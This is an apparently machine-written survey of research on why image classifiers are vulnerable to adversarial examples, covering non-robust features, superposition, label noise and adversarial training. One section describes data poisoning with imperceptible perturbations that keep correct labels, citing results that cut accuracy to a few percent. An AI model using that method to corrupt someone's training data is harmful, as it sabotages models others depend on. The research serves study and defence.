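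These checks compare the two ends of the scale, and the cases in between are harder to interpret. Crawford and colleagues accept that bugs and features probably lie on a continuum. The measure may also be biased at small budgets. Some pictures are already so close to the attacked network's decision boundary that a slight change to a real feature could move them across. The copies would barely react to such a small change, so the measure would count it as a bug, and the 64.3% may therefore be too high.

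### Could networks share their bugs?

The measure could also be wrong in the other direction. It counts any perturbation that strongly affects all the networks as a change to features of the data, but networks might share a weakness for some other reason. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) proposes one such reason.

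Superposition means that a network represents more concepts than a layer has dimensions. Each concept has a direction in the layer, and because there are too many for all of them to be at right angles, some directions overlap. If concept $i$ has direction $v_i$ and is present with strength $a_i$, then reading off concept $j$ gives

$$a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i \,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

The first term is the right answer and the second is interference from other concepts. An ordinary picture contains only a few concepts, so the interference is small, but an attacker can create combinations that never occur naturally. For example, if 100 unrelated concepts each overlap with "cat" by 0.1, raising each by 0.05 adds 0.5 to the reading for "cat".

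Stevinson and colleagues tested this on an artificial task. The input is several groups of numbers, and the correct answer is the group with the largest total. The network has to pass this information through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are groups. Because the rule is known, the researchers could check that an attack had changed the network's answer without changing the correct one. PGD's perturbations pointed close to the direction the theory predicted, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. A score of 1 means the same direction, and random perturbations score about 0. The rate at which attacks transferred between networks rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' arrangements of concepts became more alike.

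Correlations in the training data influence how a network arranges its concepts, so networks trained on similar data tend to develop similar interference. This would explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks even if parts of the perturbation are not useful patterns. The researchers found the predicted structure in image classifiers too, though in most of these they had added a narrow layer to force the concepts to overlap. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports experiments on toy models and a ResNet-18 and concludes that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples. It also suggests that perturbations look like noise because the attack changes many features whose only connection to the target is that their directions overlap with it.

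Stevinson and colleagues present their account as an addition to existing ones, and it is compatible with the MIT group's results. In the Stevinson group's artificial task, the best perturbation normally raises both the real evidence for the target class and the interfering concepts, so a new network could still learn something true from it. But if ordinary perturbations are mixtures of this kind, Crawford's measure would classify the whole mixture as a feature.

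### Poisoned training data

In an addendum to his comment, Nakkiran pointed out that the shifted-label experiment has a practical consequence for data poisoning, which means tampering with training data so that a model trained on them goes wrong. In the MIT group's dataset, a picture of a dog with the faint pattern of a frog has the label "frog", and a new network learns to recognise real frogs from such pictures. Because the names of the classes make no difference to a network, it should learn to call real frogs "dogs" if the same pictures keep their correct label, "dog". Every label in such a dataset would look right to a person, and the changes to the pictures would be too small to see.

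Nakkiran calculated from the MIT group's figures that a network trained this way would give the attacker's chosen wrong label for 43.7% of test photographs. He didn't run the experiment, but *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021) reports a very similar one. They perturbed all the CIFAR-10 training pictures, kept the correct labels, and trained new networks on them. A ResNet-18's accuracy on ordinary test photographs fell from 94.56% to 6.25%, which is worse than guessing. Random noise of the same size lowered it only to 90.52%. *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective* (2022) reports an accuracy of 8.2% with a re-created version of the dataset.

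The network labelled 99.99% of the perturbed training pictures correctly, but only 6.16% of the same pictures without their perturbations. Its mistakes followed the pattern Nakkiran had predicted. When the attack had pushed dogs towards "cat", the new network called real cats "dogs".

Fowl and colleagues then gave each perturbed picture the label that the attacked network assigned to it, and accuracy rose from 6.25% to 75.69%, another successful repeat of the MIT group's relabelling idea. They also tested Wallace's concern that a new network could do as well merely by copying the old one's decisions. They had the CIFAR-10 network label pictures of house numbers and trained a new network on those labelled pictures. It did not reach comparable accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the perturbed photographs must have contained something that the house numbers lacked.

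The effect was even larger on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. A version of the attack that pushed every picture of a class towards the same wrong class reduced accuracy from 66.56% to 3.57% with a perturbation budget of 4/255. Fowl and colleagues suggest that companies could use such perturbations to make photographs that people post online useless as training data. Adversarial training largely defeats the method. It brought accuracy on CIFAR-10 back to 83.01%, but it takes much more computation and lowers accuracy somewhat on ordinary pictures.

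These results also bear on whether networks prefer non-robust features to visible ones. In a poisoned dataset where all dogs carry the pattern of cats, the visible dog and the faint pattern both predict the label "dog", so a network could use either. Nakkiran's argument about class names, applied to his L-infinity run, implies that a network trained on correctly labelled versions of those pictures would get 40.4% of real photographs right by following their visible content. Fowl and colleagues used the same limit on perturbation size and the same kind of class-by-class attack, but their ResNet-18 got only 7.25% right. They ran 250 attack steps to Nakkiran's 10 and made other refinements, so their perturbations probably contained a stronger signal. When that signal was strong enough, the network largely ignored what a person would see in the picture.

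## Does the vulnerability come from the data or from the training?

Useful features and bugs can both make a network vulnerable, and in either case the weakness could come from the data or from the training. Ordinary photographs might contain fragile patterns that any good learner would pick up, or something about standard training might produce fragile networks whatever the pictures are like.

### The argument from the robust dataset

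Engstrom and colleagues base their answer on the robust dataset. A network trained in the standard way on its rebuilt pictures resisted small perturbations much better than one trained the same way on the original photographs.

Only the data had changed. The more robust network was still trained in the standard way, with a ResNet design, far more parameters than training pictures, batch normalisation (which rescales the numbers inside the network) and stochastic gradient descent (which adjusts the parameters in small steps). So none of these, alone or together, makes a network vulnerable regardless of the data.

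This refutes only claims about every possible dataset, so standard training could still be part of the cause when the data are ordinary photographs. Likewise, adversarial training on the original photographs gives a fairly robust network, so the photographs alone don't make a network vulnerable.

The counterexample also holds only for small perturbations, since this robustness fades quickly as they get larger. And the MIT group needed an adversarially trained model to build the dataset, so the features kept in the images depended on a change in training.

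Engstrom and colleagues claim that vulnerability to adversarial examples can't be completely separated from the dataset. They don't claim that the dataset is the only cause, and their second "non-claim" is "Adversarial examples are purely a result of the dataset". A dataset may contain useful non-robust features that a particular network never learns, and perhaps only certain architectures can learn the ones that cause adversarial examples.

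### Adversarial squares

Nakkiran's black and white images have no fragile patterns to learn. Each image is the size of a CIFAR-10 photograph and is either all black (−1) or all white (+1), with a random shift of up to 0.1 in either direction added to each pixel. The task is to name the colour, but 10% of the labels are wrong.

A simple linear rule solves this task. It adds up the pixel values and classifies a picture as white if the total is positive. Every pixel in a white picture is at least 0.9, so an attacker who changes each one by less than 0.9 can't make the total negative. The rule therefore withstands L-infinity perturbations up to 0.9.

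Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these pictures until it matched 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A perturbation of 0.01 was then enough to change its classification of almost every test picture. That perturbation is half a percent of the distance from black to white, and a tenth of the largest random shift already in the pictures. When he instead stopped training after one epoch, the network was robust.

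The difference comes from memorising the wrong labels. Two white pictures differ by at most 0.2 at any pixel, but if one of them has the label "black", the network must give them opposite answers. The simple rule can change from a clear "white" to a clear "black" over a distance of at least 1.8. A network that makes the same change within 0.2 must be at least nine times as steep somewhere. A function's greatest steepness is its Lipschitz constant, and where a function is steep, a small change in the input can cause a large change in the output.

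Both kinds of noise, the random shifts and the wrong labels, are necessary. Without the shifts, all white pictures would be identical, and no network could label some of them differently. The shifts make each picture distinct, so the network can memorise its wrong label. If every label were correct, the simple boundary would fit every picture and there would be nothing to memorise.

Memorisation alone does not explain why 0.01 was enough, though. Any white test picture is within 0.2 of any mislabelled white training picture, so an attacker allowed changes of up to 0.2 can always turn one into the other. But a network could in principle memorise each wrong label only in a tiny region around the mislabelled picture, which a perturbation of 0.01 would almost never reach. The ResNet-18 evidently did not confine the wrong labels to such small regions, and the reason must lie in how networks learn.

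Engstrom and colleagues welcomed the squares as a demonstration that overfitting can cause adversarial examples. They also said the squares supported their argument from the robust dataset, because the same kind of network doesn't become vulnerable when trained on squares without wrong labels. Both readings are fair, because the wrong labels are in the data but make the network vulnerable only when training continues until it has memorised them.

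### Do wrong labels matter in practice?

Neural networks can often memorise many wrong labels and still classify new pictures well, which researchers call benign overfitting. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) showed that this can make them vulnerable to attack. Suppose most pictures fall into small clusters, each containing only one true class. With enough training pictures, every cluster will contain at least one with a wrong label. Any classifier that fits all the labels is then vulnerable throughout those clusters, because an attacker can move a picture onto its mislabelled neighbour.

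If the clusters are equally common and there are $K$ of them, with a share $\eta$ of wrong labels, the number of training pictures needed is

$$m \ge \frac{K}{\eta}\,\log\frac{K}{\delta}$$

where $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. Nakkiran's squares form two clusters, one white and one black. With 10% wrong labels and $\delta$ at 1%, about 106 pictures are enough to guarantee that a perturbation of 0.2 can fool the network on any test picture.

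Sanyal and colleagues tested the idea on a task much like Nakkiran's. They made 4,000 training pictures by adding random noise to one handwritten 0 and one handwritten 1, then switched some of the labels. When the image noise was weak, the network couldn't memorise the wrong labels and stayed robust. With stronger noise it memorised them all, and the error rate under attack rose sharply. At the highest level of image noise, errors on ordinary test pictures stayed near zero over a range of shares of switched labels, while errors under attack jumped. The adversarial examples also gathered near mislabelled training pictures in the network's internal representation, as the theory predicts.

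Real datasets contain wrong labels too. Sanyal and colleagues found several in CIFAR-10 and MNIST by looking at training pictures that adversarially trained networks got wrong. They also gave random labels to 15% of MNIST. A network with standard training fitted every label, while an adversarially trained one missed 997, 994 of them from the randomised pictures. Adversarial training can thus stop a network from fitting some wrong labels, but 15% of MNIST is several thousand pictures, so this network must still have memorised most of them.

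Adversarially trained networks also fail to learn some correctly labelled but unusual pictures, such as a rare kind of cat, and then misclassify similar pictures in the test set. This is another reason adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy, besides the loss of useful non-robust features that the MIT group proposed. For example, as the L2 budget used in training rose from 0 to 1, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 99.98% to 86.03% on its training photographs and from 95.25% to 81.62% on the test set.

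Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, removed the assumption about clusters. They count how many balls, each with a radius of half the perturbation budget, are needed to cover every place where a picture can occur. If this number is $N$ and

$$m \ge \frac{8N}{\eta}\,\log\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

then an attacker can fool any classifier that fits all $m$ labels on at least a quarter of pictures. Two pictures in the same ball are always within the budget of each other, so one wrong label in a ball endangers everything else there.

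The guarantee is very general, but it needs an impossible amount of data. Covering the space of MNIST images for an L-infinity budget of 0.2 would take roughly $10^{784}$ training examples, whereas experiments show the effect with 50,000. Paleka and Sanyal also proved that the bound can't be improved much without further assumptions. For points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, some classifier can memorise exponentially many labels, including wrong ones, and remain robust almost everywhere.

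So the effect in real networks must depend on the way they memorise. Paleka and Sanyal illustrate this with pictures that all lie on a line in a plane. One classifier changes its answer only in a tiny interval around each mislabelled point. Another does the same on the line, but just above the line its region of wrong answers widens into the head of a T. The correctly labelled points under that head keep their correct answers, but a small upward push moves them into the wrong region. If networks behave like this, and change their answers smoothly in directions where there are no data, a few wrong labels can make many pictures vulnerable. This could be how a perturbation of 0.01 fooled Nakkiran's network. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion in a mathematical setting, where fitting the noise makes the error under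 attack very large even though the true function is robust.

However, wrong labels probably explain little of the vulnerability of ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers. Paleka and Sanyal trained ResNet-34 networks on labels from human annotators, about 9% of which were wrong. These networks were almost as robust as networks trained on the original labels, while random errors at the same rate reduced robustness more. People tend to mislabel unusual pictures, so their errors leave few similar pictures open to attack. The original labels contain few errors, which can hardly account for the near-total failure of ordinary classifiers under attack. Sanyal and colleagues likewise concluded that removing wrong labels would not be enough to make networks robust.

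### Can training create the weakness without any noise?

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, proved that standard training can produce a vulnerable network even with correct labels and unlimited data. They assume that each picture is a sum of a few building blocks from a large collection, plus noise. With $d$ possible blocks $M_1, \dots, M_d$, a typical picture uses only about $k$ of them, and each block in the picture counts for or against the label. The network has one hidden layer. After standard training, many of its neurons have weights of roughly the form

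$$w \approx M_j + \frac{k}{d}\sum_{i \ne j} \pm M_i$$

The first term detects one building block and is robust. The sum, which Allen-Zhu and Li call a dense mixture, contains a small contribution from each of the other blocks.

The mixture builds up because each step of gradient descent moves the weights in whatever direction agrees with the labels on average. Every block correlates slightly with the label, positively or negatively, so every neuron picks up a little of each. The mixture barely changes a neuron's response to an ordinary picture, which contains only a few blocks. But an attacker can add a tiny amount of every block at once, and the small responses then add up. For inputs of equal length, the mixture responds about $\sqrt{d}$ times as strongly to such a perturbation as to an ordinary picture, where $d$ is the number of blocks. This is a factor of about 100 for 10,000 blocks.

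The direction of the attack depends on the labels and the building blocks, not on the network's random starting weights. The same perturbation therefore works against separately trained networks, which would explain why attacks transfer in this setting.

A robust network would fit the training data just as well. Gradient descent doesn't find it, but adversarial training does, removing the mixtures by changing the weights only slightly. Allen-Zhu and Li call this feature purification. In their account, adversarial training cleans up a small part of each feature the network already has, whereas in the MIT group's account it makes the network give less weight to non-robust features.

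Experiments with AlexNet and a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 gave some support for this. Most neurons' weights were very similar before and after adversarial training. But the ResNet-34's ordinary accuracy fell from over 80% to above 65%, which the theory does not predict, so adversarial training apparently removes something more useful from real networks than a faint mixture.

In the one case where mathematicians can follow the whole training process, Allen-Zhu and Li say that the vulnerability requires, in some sense, both the structure of the data and the bias of gradient descent. With certain simpler kinds of data, standard training finds the most robust classifier by itself.

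They see their theorem as strong support for the 2019 paper, because a network that generalises well is still non-robust. But the dense mixture doesn't fit neatly into either World 1 or World 2. Its direction correlates with the correct label, so it is a useful feature under the MIT group's definition. Yet it contributes almost nothing to the network's answers on ordinary pictures, even though the network is sensitive to it.

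In Allen-Zhu and Li's setting, a new network trained on relabelled adversarial examples could learn the direction of the mixture and should then do better than chance on ordinary pictures. Its success would show that the perturbations contained real information about the classes, but not that the first network had relied on that information.

### Is superposition the cause?

Superposition is another partial cause inside the network. It is the overlap between concepts that occurs when a network represents more of them than a layer has dimensions. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, by Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis of the company Goodfire, suggests that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples.

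Gorton and Lewis first studied small networks trained to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Rare features seldom interfere with one another, so a network can pack more of them into the same space. The researchers therefore controlled superposition, measured as the number of features per dimension, by varying how often each feature occurred. They attacked the networks with perturbations a tenth as large as the average input. Vulnerability rose with superposition, and the correlation was about 0.99 for attacks calculated from the weights. Adversarial training reduced both superposition and vulnerability.

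Nobody knows the true features of a real image classifier, so the evidence there is less direct. Gorton and Lewis took ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet with different degrees of robustness and fitted sparse autoencoders to them. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each of a layer's outputs from only a few entries. The outputs of more robust networks were easier to rebuild, which would make sense if those networks contained less superposition. Adversarial examples also activated more dictionary entries than ordinary pictures, 2.8 times as many in the last layer under PGD. But Gorton and Lewis could not change the superposition in a real network and see whether its robustness changed, so they can't say how much of the vulnerability superposition causes.

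Despite their paper's title, Stevinson and colleagues accept the MIT group's main experimental result. They think a new network can learn from relabelled adversarial examples because the perturbations activate combinations of useful parts of the old network. The two groups disagree about what makes a feature fragile. In 2019, the MIT group treated fragile patterns as something models find in the data. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on whether its direction overlaps with those that matter for the decision. Both claims can be true, since correlations in the data influence how a network arranges its features.

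In the ICML 2026 version of their paper, Stevinson and colleagues removed superposition from their artificial task by giving the narrow layer as many dimensions as there were classes. The network learned a direction for each class at right angles to the others, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. Any perturbation large enough to change the network's answer also changed the correct answer.

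Their results for vision transformers, image classifiers that process a picture as a series of small patches, are less clear-cut. For each attack, they measured how strongly the perturbation pushed the network towards every class other than the original and the target, and compared this with the push predicted from the overlap between the class directions. The correlation was 0.89 with only two dimensions for CIFAR-10's ten classes, but 0.16 with ten dimensions. Robustness to attack nevertheless stayed low at every width, according to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026). Overlap between classes in the last layer therefore can't be the main reason the wider networks were vulnerable, although overlap between other features in earlier layers might be.

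Stevinson and colleagues also found that a network can compress its features without a narrow layer. As they strengthened weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, the number of dimensions the network effectively used fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. So an ordinary training choice can produce the kind of overlap that attacks exploit. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

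In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) found that adversarial training doesn't consistently reduce superposition, as would be expected if superposition were the main cause. They also used sparse autoencoders, but estimated how many features a layer effectively used from how evenly its activity was spread over the dictionary. On two-class tasks, adversarial training increased this number up to twofold. On ten-class tasks, the number often fell, by up to 60%, and wider networks were more likely to gain features than narrow ones. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half of their features while deep layers gained up to four times as many.

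This is evidence against the simple rule that fewer features mean more robustness. It doesn't rule out superposition as a cause, because a network could represent more features but arrange them so that the overlaps do less harm. Gorton and Lewis had noticed something similar in their small networks, which were often more robust after adversarial training than their amount of superposition would suggest. Both groups also depend on sparse autoencoders, which may not recover the features a network uses. Shi and colleagues conclude that controlled experiments link overlapping features to vulnerability, but that nobody has established how common this mechanism is in ordinary deep networks, or whether their vulnerability requires it.

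## What is a non-robust feature, and is the definition sound?

Whether fragile features come from the data or from the network depends partly on what counts as a feature. Ilyas and colleagues counted any function of the image as a feature. They called a feature useful if it correlates with the label, and non-robust if an attack can destroy that correlation. In his second comment, Goh asked what useful, non-robust features look like, and he searched for them among linear features, as in his leakage test.

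### Linear features

A linear feature is a weighted sum of the pixel values. Let $a$ be the list of weights and $x$ a picture from which the average picture has been subtracted. The definition requires a variance of one, so Goh divided the sum by its standard deviation over the data:

$$f(x) = \frac{a \cdot x}{\|a\|_\Sigma}, \qquad \|a\|_\Sigma = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(a \cdot x)^2\big]}$$

If an attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$, linearity gives

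$$y f(x+\delta) = y f(x) + \frac{y\,(a \cdot \delta)}{\|a\|_\Sigma}$$

The attacker can change only the last term. The label $y$ is +1 or −1, so it only changes the sign, and the budget allows $-\delta$ whenever it allows $\delta$. The lowest value of $y\,(a\cdot\delta)$ is therefore the same for every picture, namely $-\varepsilon\|a\|_*$. Here $\|a\|_*$ is the dual norm, the largest value $a \cdot \delta$ can reach when $\delta$ has size 1. For an L2 budget it is the ordinary length of $a$, and for an L-infinity budget it is the sum of the weights' absolute values. Averaging over the data gives

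$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Big] = \mathbb{E}\big[y f(x)\big] - \varepsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{\|a\|_\Sigma}$$

The left side is the feature's robust usefulness, which equals the ordinary correlation with the label minus a penalty that grows with the budget. The penalty is large when real pictures vary little along the direction $a$, because even a small attack is then large compared with the natural variation.

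Goh applied this to the trucks and frogs in CIFAR-10. He used the singular vectors of the data as features. These are perpendicular patterns, ordered by how much the pictures vary along them. He plotted each pattern's usefulness against its robustness. Fine-grained patterns were less robust than smooth ones, but they were also less useful. None of the patterns seemed to be both useful and non-robust, so Goh combined them to build features that were.

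### Adding up many weak signals

In one construction, Goh kept only the patterns below a robustness threshold, gave each the sign that made it correlate positively with the label, and added them up. The idea came from earlier work by Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues.

A made-up example shows why this works. Suppose an input has 10,000 coordinates, and each one equals 0.02 times the label plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single coordinate has a correlation of only 0.02 with the label, and its sign matches the label 50.8% of the time. In the sum of all the coordinates, the label contributes 10,000 × 0.02 = 200, while the noise has a standard deviation of only √10,000 = 100. The correlation is

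$$\frac{200}{\sqrt{200^2 + 100^2}} \approx 0.89$$

and the sign of the sum is right 97.7% of the time.

The weights are all 1, so $\|a\|_2 = 100$ and $\|a\|_\Sigma \approx 224$. The penalty for an L2 change of 2 is 2 × 100/224 ≈ 0.89, which reduces the robust usefulness to zero. The inputs have a length of about 100, so this is a 2% change. It shifts each coordinate by 0.02, just enough to cancel the label's contribution.

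Goh thought this construction was closest to what the MIT group had in mind. The sum contains real information about the label, but it is spread so thinly that a small attack can remove it everywhere at once.

### Mixing a good feature with noise

Goh's other construction mixes a useful, robust feature with a useless, non-robust one. Suppose an input has a coordinate $s$ with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 with the label. Another coordinate, $n$, is pure noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The mixed feature is $s + 100n$.

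| Feature | Correlation with the label | Penalty at an L2 budget of 0.05 | Robust usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s$ | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| $n$ | 0 | 5.00 | −5.00 |
| $s + 100n$ | 0.57 | 3.54 | −2.97 |

The weight of 100 gives the noise the same variance as the signal, so the mixture has a variance of 2 and a correlation of 0.8/√2 ≈ 0.57. An attacker who shifts $n$ by 0.05 moves the mixture by 5, far outside its usual range. The robust usefulness can therefore fall below −1, although an ordinary correlation cannot.

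By the 2019 definition, the mixture is a useful, non-robust feature, even though all its usefulness comes from $s$, which is robust, and nearly all its fragility comes from $n$, which is unrelated to the label. Goh called this cross-contamination and considered it a flaw in the definition.

The flaw affects the paper's main distinction. A model that gives a large weight to a meaningless measurement fits the MIT group's description of World 1, in which adversarial examples are bugs. But the formula would count what this model computes as a useful, non-robust feature, and such features are supposed to distinguish World 2 from World 1.

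### Do the experiments avoid the problem?

Engstrom and colleagues agreed that their definition allows contaminated features, but argued that such features can't explain the result from the shifted-label dataset. With two classes, shifting the labels means switching them. An attack on $s + 100n$ changes almost nothing except $n$, so $n$ now predicts the new label while $s$ still matches the old one. A new classifier can learn to use $n$, which is only noise in real data, or to use $s$ the wrong way round, and neither does better than guessing on the original test set.

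With the sum of weak signals, by contrast, an L2 change of 4 shifts each coordinate by 0.04, which turns a trace of 0.02 for the old label into an equal trace for the new one. The relabelled data then have the same distribution as ordinary data, and with enough examples a new classifier learns the correct rule. The MIT group's network did learn to classify real photographs, as one would expect if the attack had changed features of this sort. Goh had also noticed that the experiment distinguishes his two constructions, although the definition does not.

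The argument holds exactly for linear models but is less certain for deep networks, where a second network might recover the first network's whole decision boundary, as in the dimpled manifold sketch.

Ilyas and colleagues added a remark to the revised paper, citing Goh, in which they concede that their framework may not capture non-robust features "exactly as we intuitively might think of them". They say their experiments support a stronger statement than their definitions can express, and they leave a better definition to future work.

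### Does every dataset have non-robust features?

Nakkiran made a more basic objection in a note to his comment, calling the definition "vacuous". He argued that every data distribution has non-robust features in this sense, so finding them in CIFAR-10 would reveal nothing about that dataset. He added that every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all the data.

His black and white squares can illustrate this. Let $f$ be the simple robust rule that gives +1 for white pictures and −1 for black ones. Define $f'$ to equal $f$ on every picture that can occur and $-f$ on every other picture. No test on real data could distinguish the two. But each picture has 3,072 values, all within 0.1 of pure black or pure white, and some of them are almost certain to lie within 0.01 of the edge of that range. Moving one of these values past the edge produces a picture that cannot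 occur, which flips the sign of $f'$.

Goh's contaminated feature illustrates the same point when the noise $n$ is always 0 in the data. In that case, $s + 100n$ equals $s$ on every real input, but its robust usefulness at a perturbation budget of 0.05 is 0.8 − 5 = −4.2.

Nakkiran wanted an intrinsic definition, which would depend only on the geometry of the data and not on the type of classifier or the particular training images, but he knew of no satisfactory one. The MIT group answered his other points in its published reply but not this one.

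The objection is correct about the formula. If any function counts as a feature, then every dataset trivially contains useful, non-robust features. The relabelling experiments are still valid because they don't depend on the formula. They show that ordinary networks with ordinary training learn something from the perturbations that helps them classify real photographs. The experiments therefore support a claim about data together with a kind of learner, and a better definition has to limit which functions count as features. Later researchers have tried several ways of doing this.

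### Entanglement with robust features

The 2019 paper's abstract describes non-robust features as brittle and "(thus) incomprehensible to humans". *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, by Jacob Springer, Melanie Mitchell and Garrett Kenyon, questions that inference. A non-robust feature might respond to a statistical accident of the dataset, unconnected to anything a person would recognise, or to a small part of a recognisable pattern, such as the texture of a dog's nose. A tiny perturbation could imitate that texture without drawing a visible nose. The researchers call this second kind of feature entangled with robust ones.

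Their test combined two of the MIT group's methods. They trained networks on relabelled adversarial images, so that the networks would learn non-robust features. They then rebuilt the test pictures from an adversarially trained model, so that only robust features would be useful. A network that had learned only unrelated accidents should do no better than chance. With shifted labels it should do worse than chance, because any robust features it had learned would point to the wrong class.

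| Dataset | Training labels | Ordinary test pictures | Rebuilt test pictures | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random | 46.8% | 21.4–23.4% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | Shifted | 21.9% | 11.1–14.3% | 10% |
| ImageNet-9 | Random | 49.2% | 24.3–31.4% | 11.1% |
| ImageNet-9 | Shifted | 38.3% | 21.8–24.4% | 11.1% |

The ranges cover source models trained with four attack budgets. Springer and colleagues conclude that standard networks learn entangled features. Leakage of robust features could explain some of the results with random labels but not those with shifted labels. On CIFAR-10, though, the shifted-label network scored only one to four points above chance, so most of the support comes from ImageNet-9, a nine-class version of ImageNet. The 21.9% is also lower than any of Nakkiran's or the MIT group's results for ordinary attacks with shifted labels.

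The test assumes that rebuilding the pictures removes non-robust features that are independent of robust ones. Crawford and colleagues found that a network trained on such pictures still learned non-robust features, so the above-chance scores could have another explanation. They interpret their finding as support for entanglement, because they think robust features contain useful non-robust ones and no dataset can include the robust features without the others. In their view, a dataset alone does not determine its features, which also depend on how a network processes the input.

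### Features defined by a kernel

Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, limited the choice of features by taking them from a formula for a network's predictions. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two pictures are. When a network is extremely wide and learns in tiny steps, its average answer to a new picture $x$ at the end of training is

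$$f(x) = \Theta(x,X)^{\top}\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\,Y$$

where $X$ is the set of training pictures and $Y$ their labels. $\Theta$ is the neural tangent kernel, which depends on the network's design. $\Theta(x,X)$ lists the new picture's similarity to each training picture, and $\Theta(X,X)$ is the table of similarities among the training pictures.

This table has eigenvectors $v_i$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which split the answer into a sum of separate functions:

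$$f(x) = \sum_i f^{(i)}(x), \qquad f^{(i)}(x) = \frac{1}{\lambda_i}\,\Theta(x,X)^{\top} v_i v_i^{\top} Y$$

Each $f^{(i)}$ is one feature. The training data and the network's architecture determine all the features, so nobody can add an artificial counterpart like $f'$. If the kernel is the dot product of two images, the features are Goh's singular vectors up to scale. The method can therefore be seen as extending his plot to non-linear networks.

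Tsilivis and Kempe also replaced correlation with accuracy. They call a feature useful if its sign gives the right label more often than guessing, and non-robust if an attack can reduce that accuracy to about zero. The decomposition helps with contamination because, in the linear case, it separates $s$ from $n$. The switch to accuracy would not remove contamination by itself, since $s + 100n$ still meets both conditions.

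They tested the method on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10's cars and planes. Many of the first 100 features for cars and planes were useful but non-robust, and these looked random to people. Goh had found no clear examples among his linear components. Non-linearity may explain the difference, but the low threshold for usefulness, which was any accuracy above 50%, may also explain it.

The features with the largest eigenvalues were mostly robust and looked similar across seven kernels. One seemed to represent a picture's main colour and another its horizontal edges. Gradient descent fits these features first, so a network of this kind learns robust features early and non-robust ones later. The lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) present the decomposition as an answer to what non-robust features are.

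Tsilivis and Kempe found a result that does not fit the 2019 framework, in which a robust classifier gives less weight to fragile features. When they kept only the robust features of a standard model, they could not get a classifier that was both reasonably accurate and robust. They then tracked the kernels of ordinary networks during adversarial training. These kernels changed quickly at the start and came to depend more on the directions with the largest eigenvalues. Adversarial training apparently creates new robust features as well as reweighting old ones. However, the exact decomposition holds only for very wide networks whose kernel stays fixed, and kernels in practical networks change during training.

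### Other definitions

Li and colleagues made the test of usefulness stricter instead of restricting the functions, building on their comparison of training methods. They treat a feature as a filter that turns one picture into another, and define its usefulness as its worst relative accuracy across those methods. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, robust features scored 0.67 and non-robust ones 0.13. The definition separates the two groups clearly, but it is stricter than an explanation of adversarial examples requires, because an attacker only needs patterns that classifiers use.

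Other definitions refer to a network's internal representation. In *Distilling Robust and Non-Robust Features in Adversarial Examples by Information Bottleneck*, Kim, Lee and Ro (2022) added noise to each unit of the representation and sorted the units by how much they could tolerate. They report that the resulting features contain information people can recognise, which is further evidence against equating "non-robust" with "incomprehensible". Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, still describe such features as both fragile and "not human interpretable", although the 2019 formula contains no condition about interpretation.

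Stevinson and colleagues hold that fragility depends on how a network represents a feature. To test this, they forced the direction for one class in their artificial task to stay at right angles to all the others. Attacks between the remaining classes then did not change that class's inputs. This result supports Nakkiran's view that a property of the data cannot be the whole explanation, at least for networks that have to compress their inputs.

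In a toy model, researchers can decide in advance which features are robust. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) did this with the small compressing networks that Gorton and Lewis had used. Elimadi multiplied 30 of the 100 inputs by 6 and called them robust. He multiplied the other 70 by 0.2 and called them non-robust. Adversarially trained networks dropped exactly those 70 at all four levels of sparsity he tested, while standard networks dropped none at two of these levels.

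The match is perfect, but this is not very surprising because the attack could change an input by a tenth of the average input's length, several times the largest value a non-robust number could take. Elimadi's choice of sizes resembles the penalty in Goh's formula, where directions with little natural variation are fragile. But the task has no labels, so it can't show whether a feature is useful in the 2019 sense, and Elimadi describes his version of the definition as an approximation.

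In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for non-robust features in unaltered photographs by comparing a standard ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one. Only the standard network correctly classified 10.0% of 50,000 ImageNet photographs, and only the adversarially trained one correctly classified another 4.3%. They argue that non-robust features mislead the standard network in this smaller group. Removing fine detail corrected the standard network's answer for 31.8% of these photographs. When the researchers transferred the fine detail to other photographs, it produced the same wrong answer only 0.17% of the time, so its effect depends on the rest of the picture.

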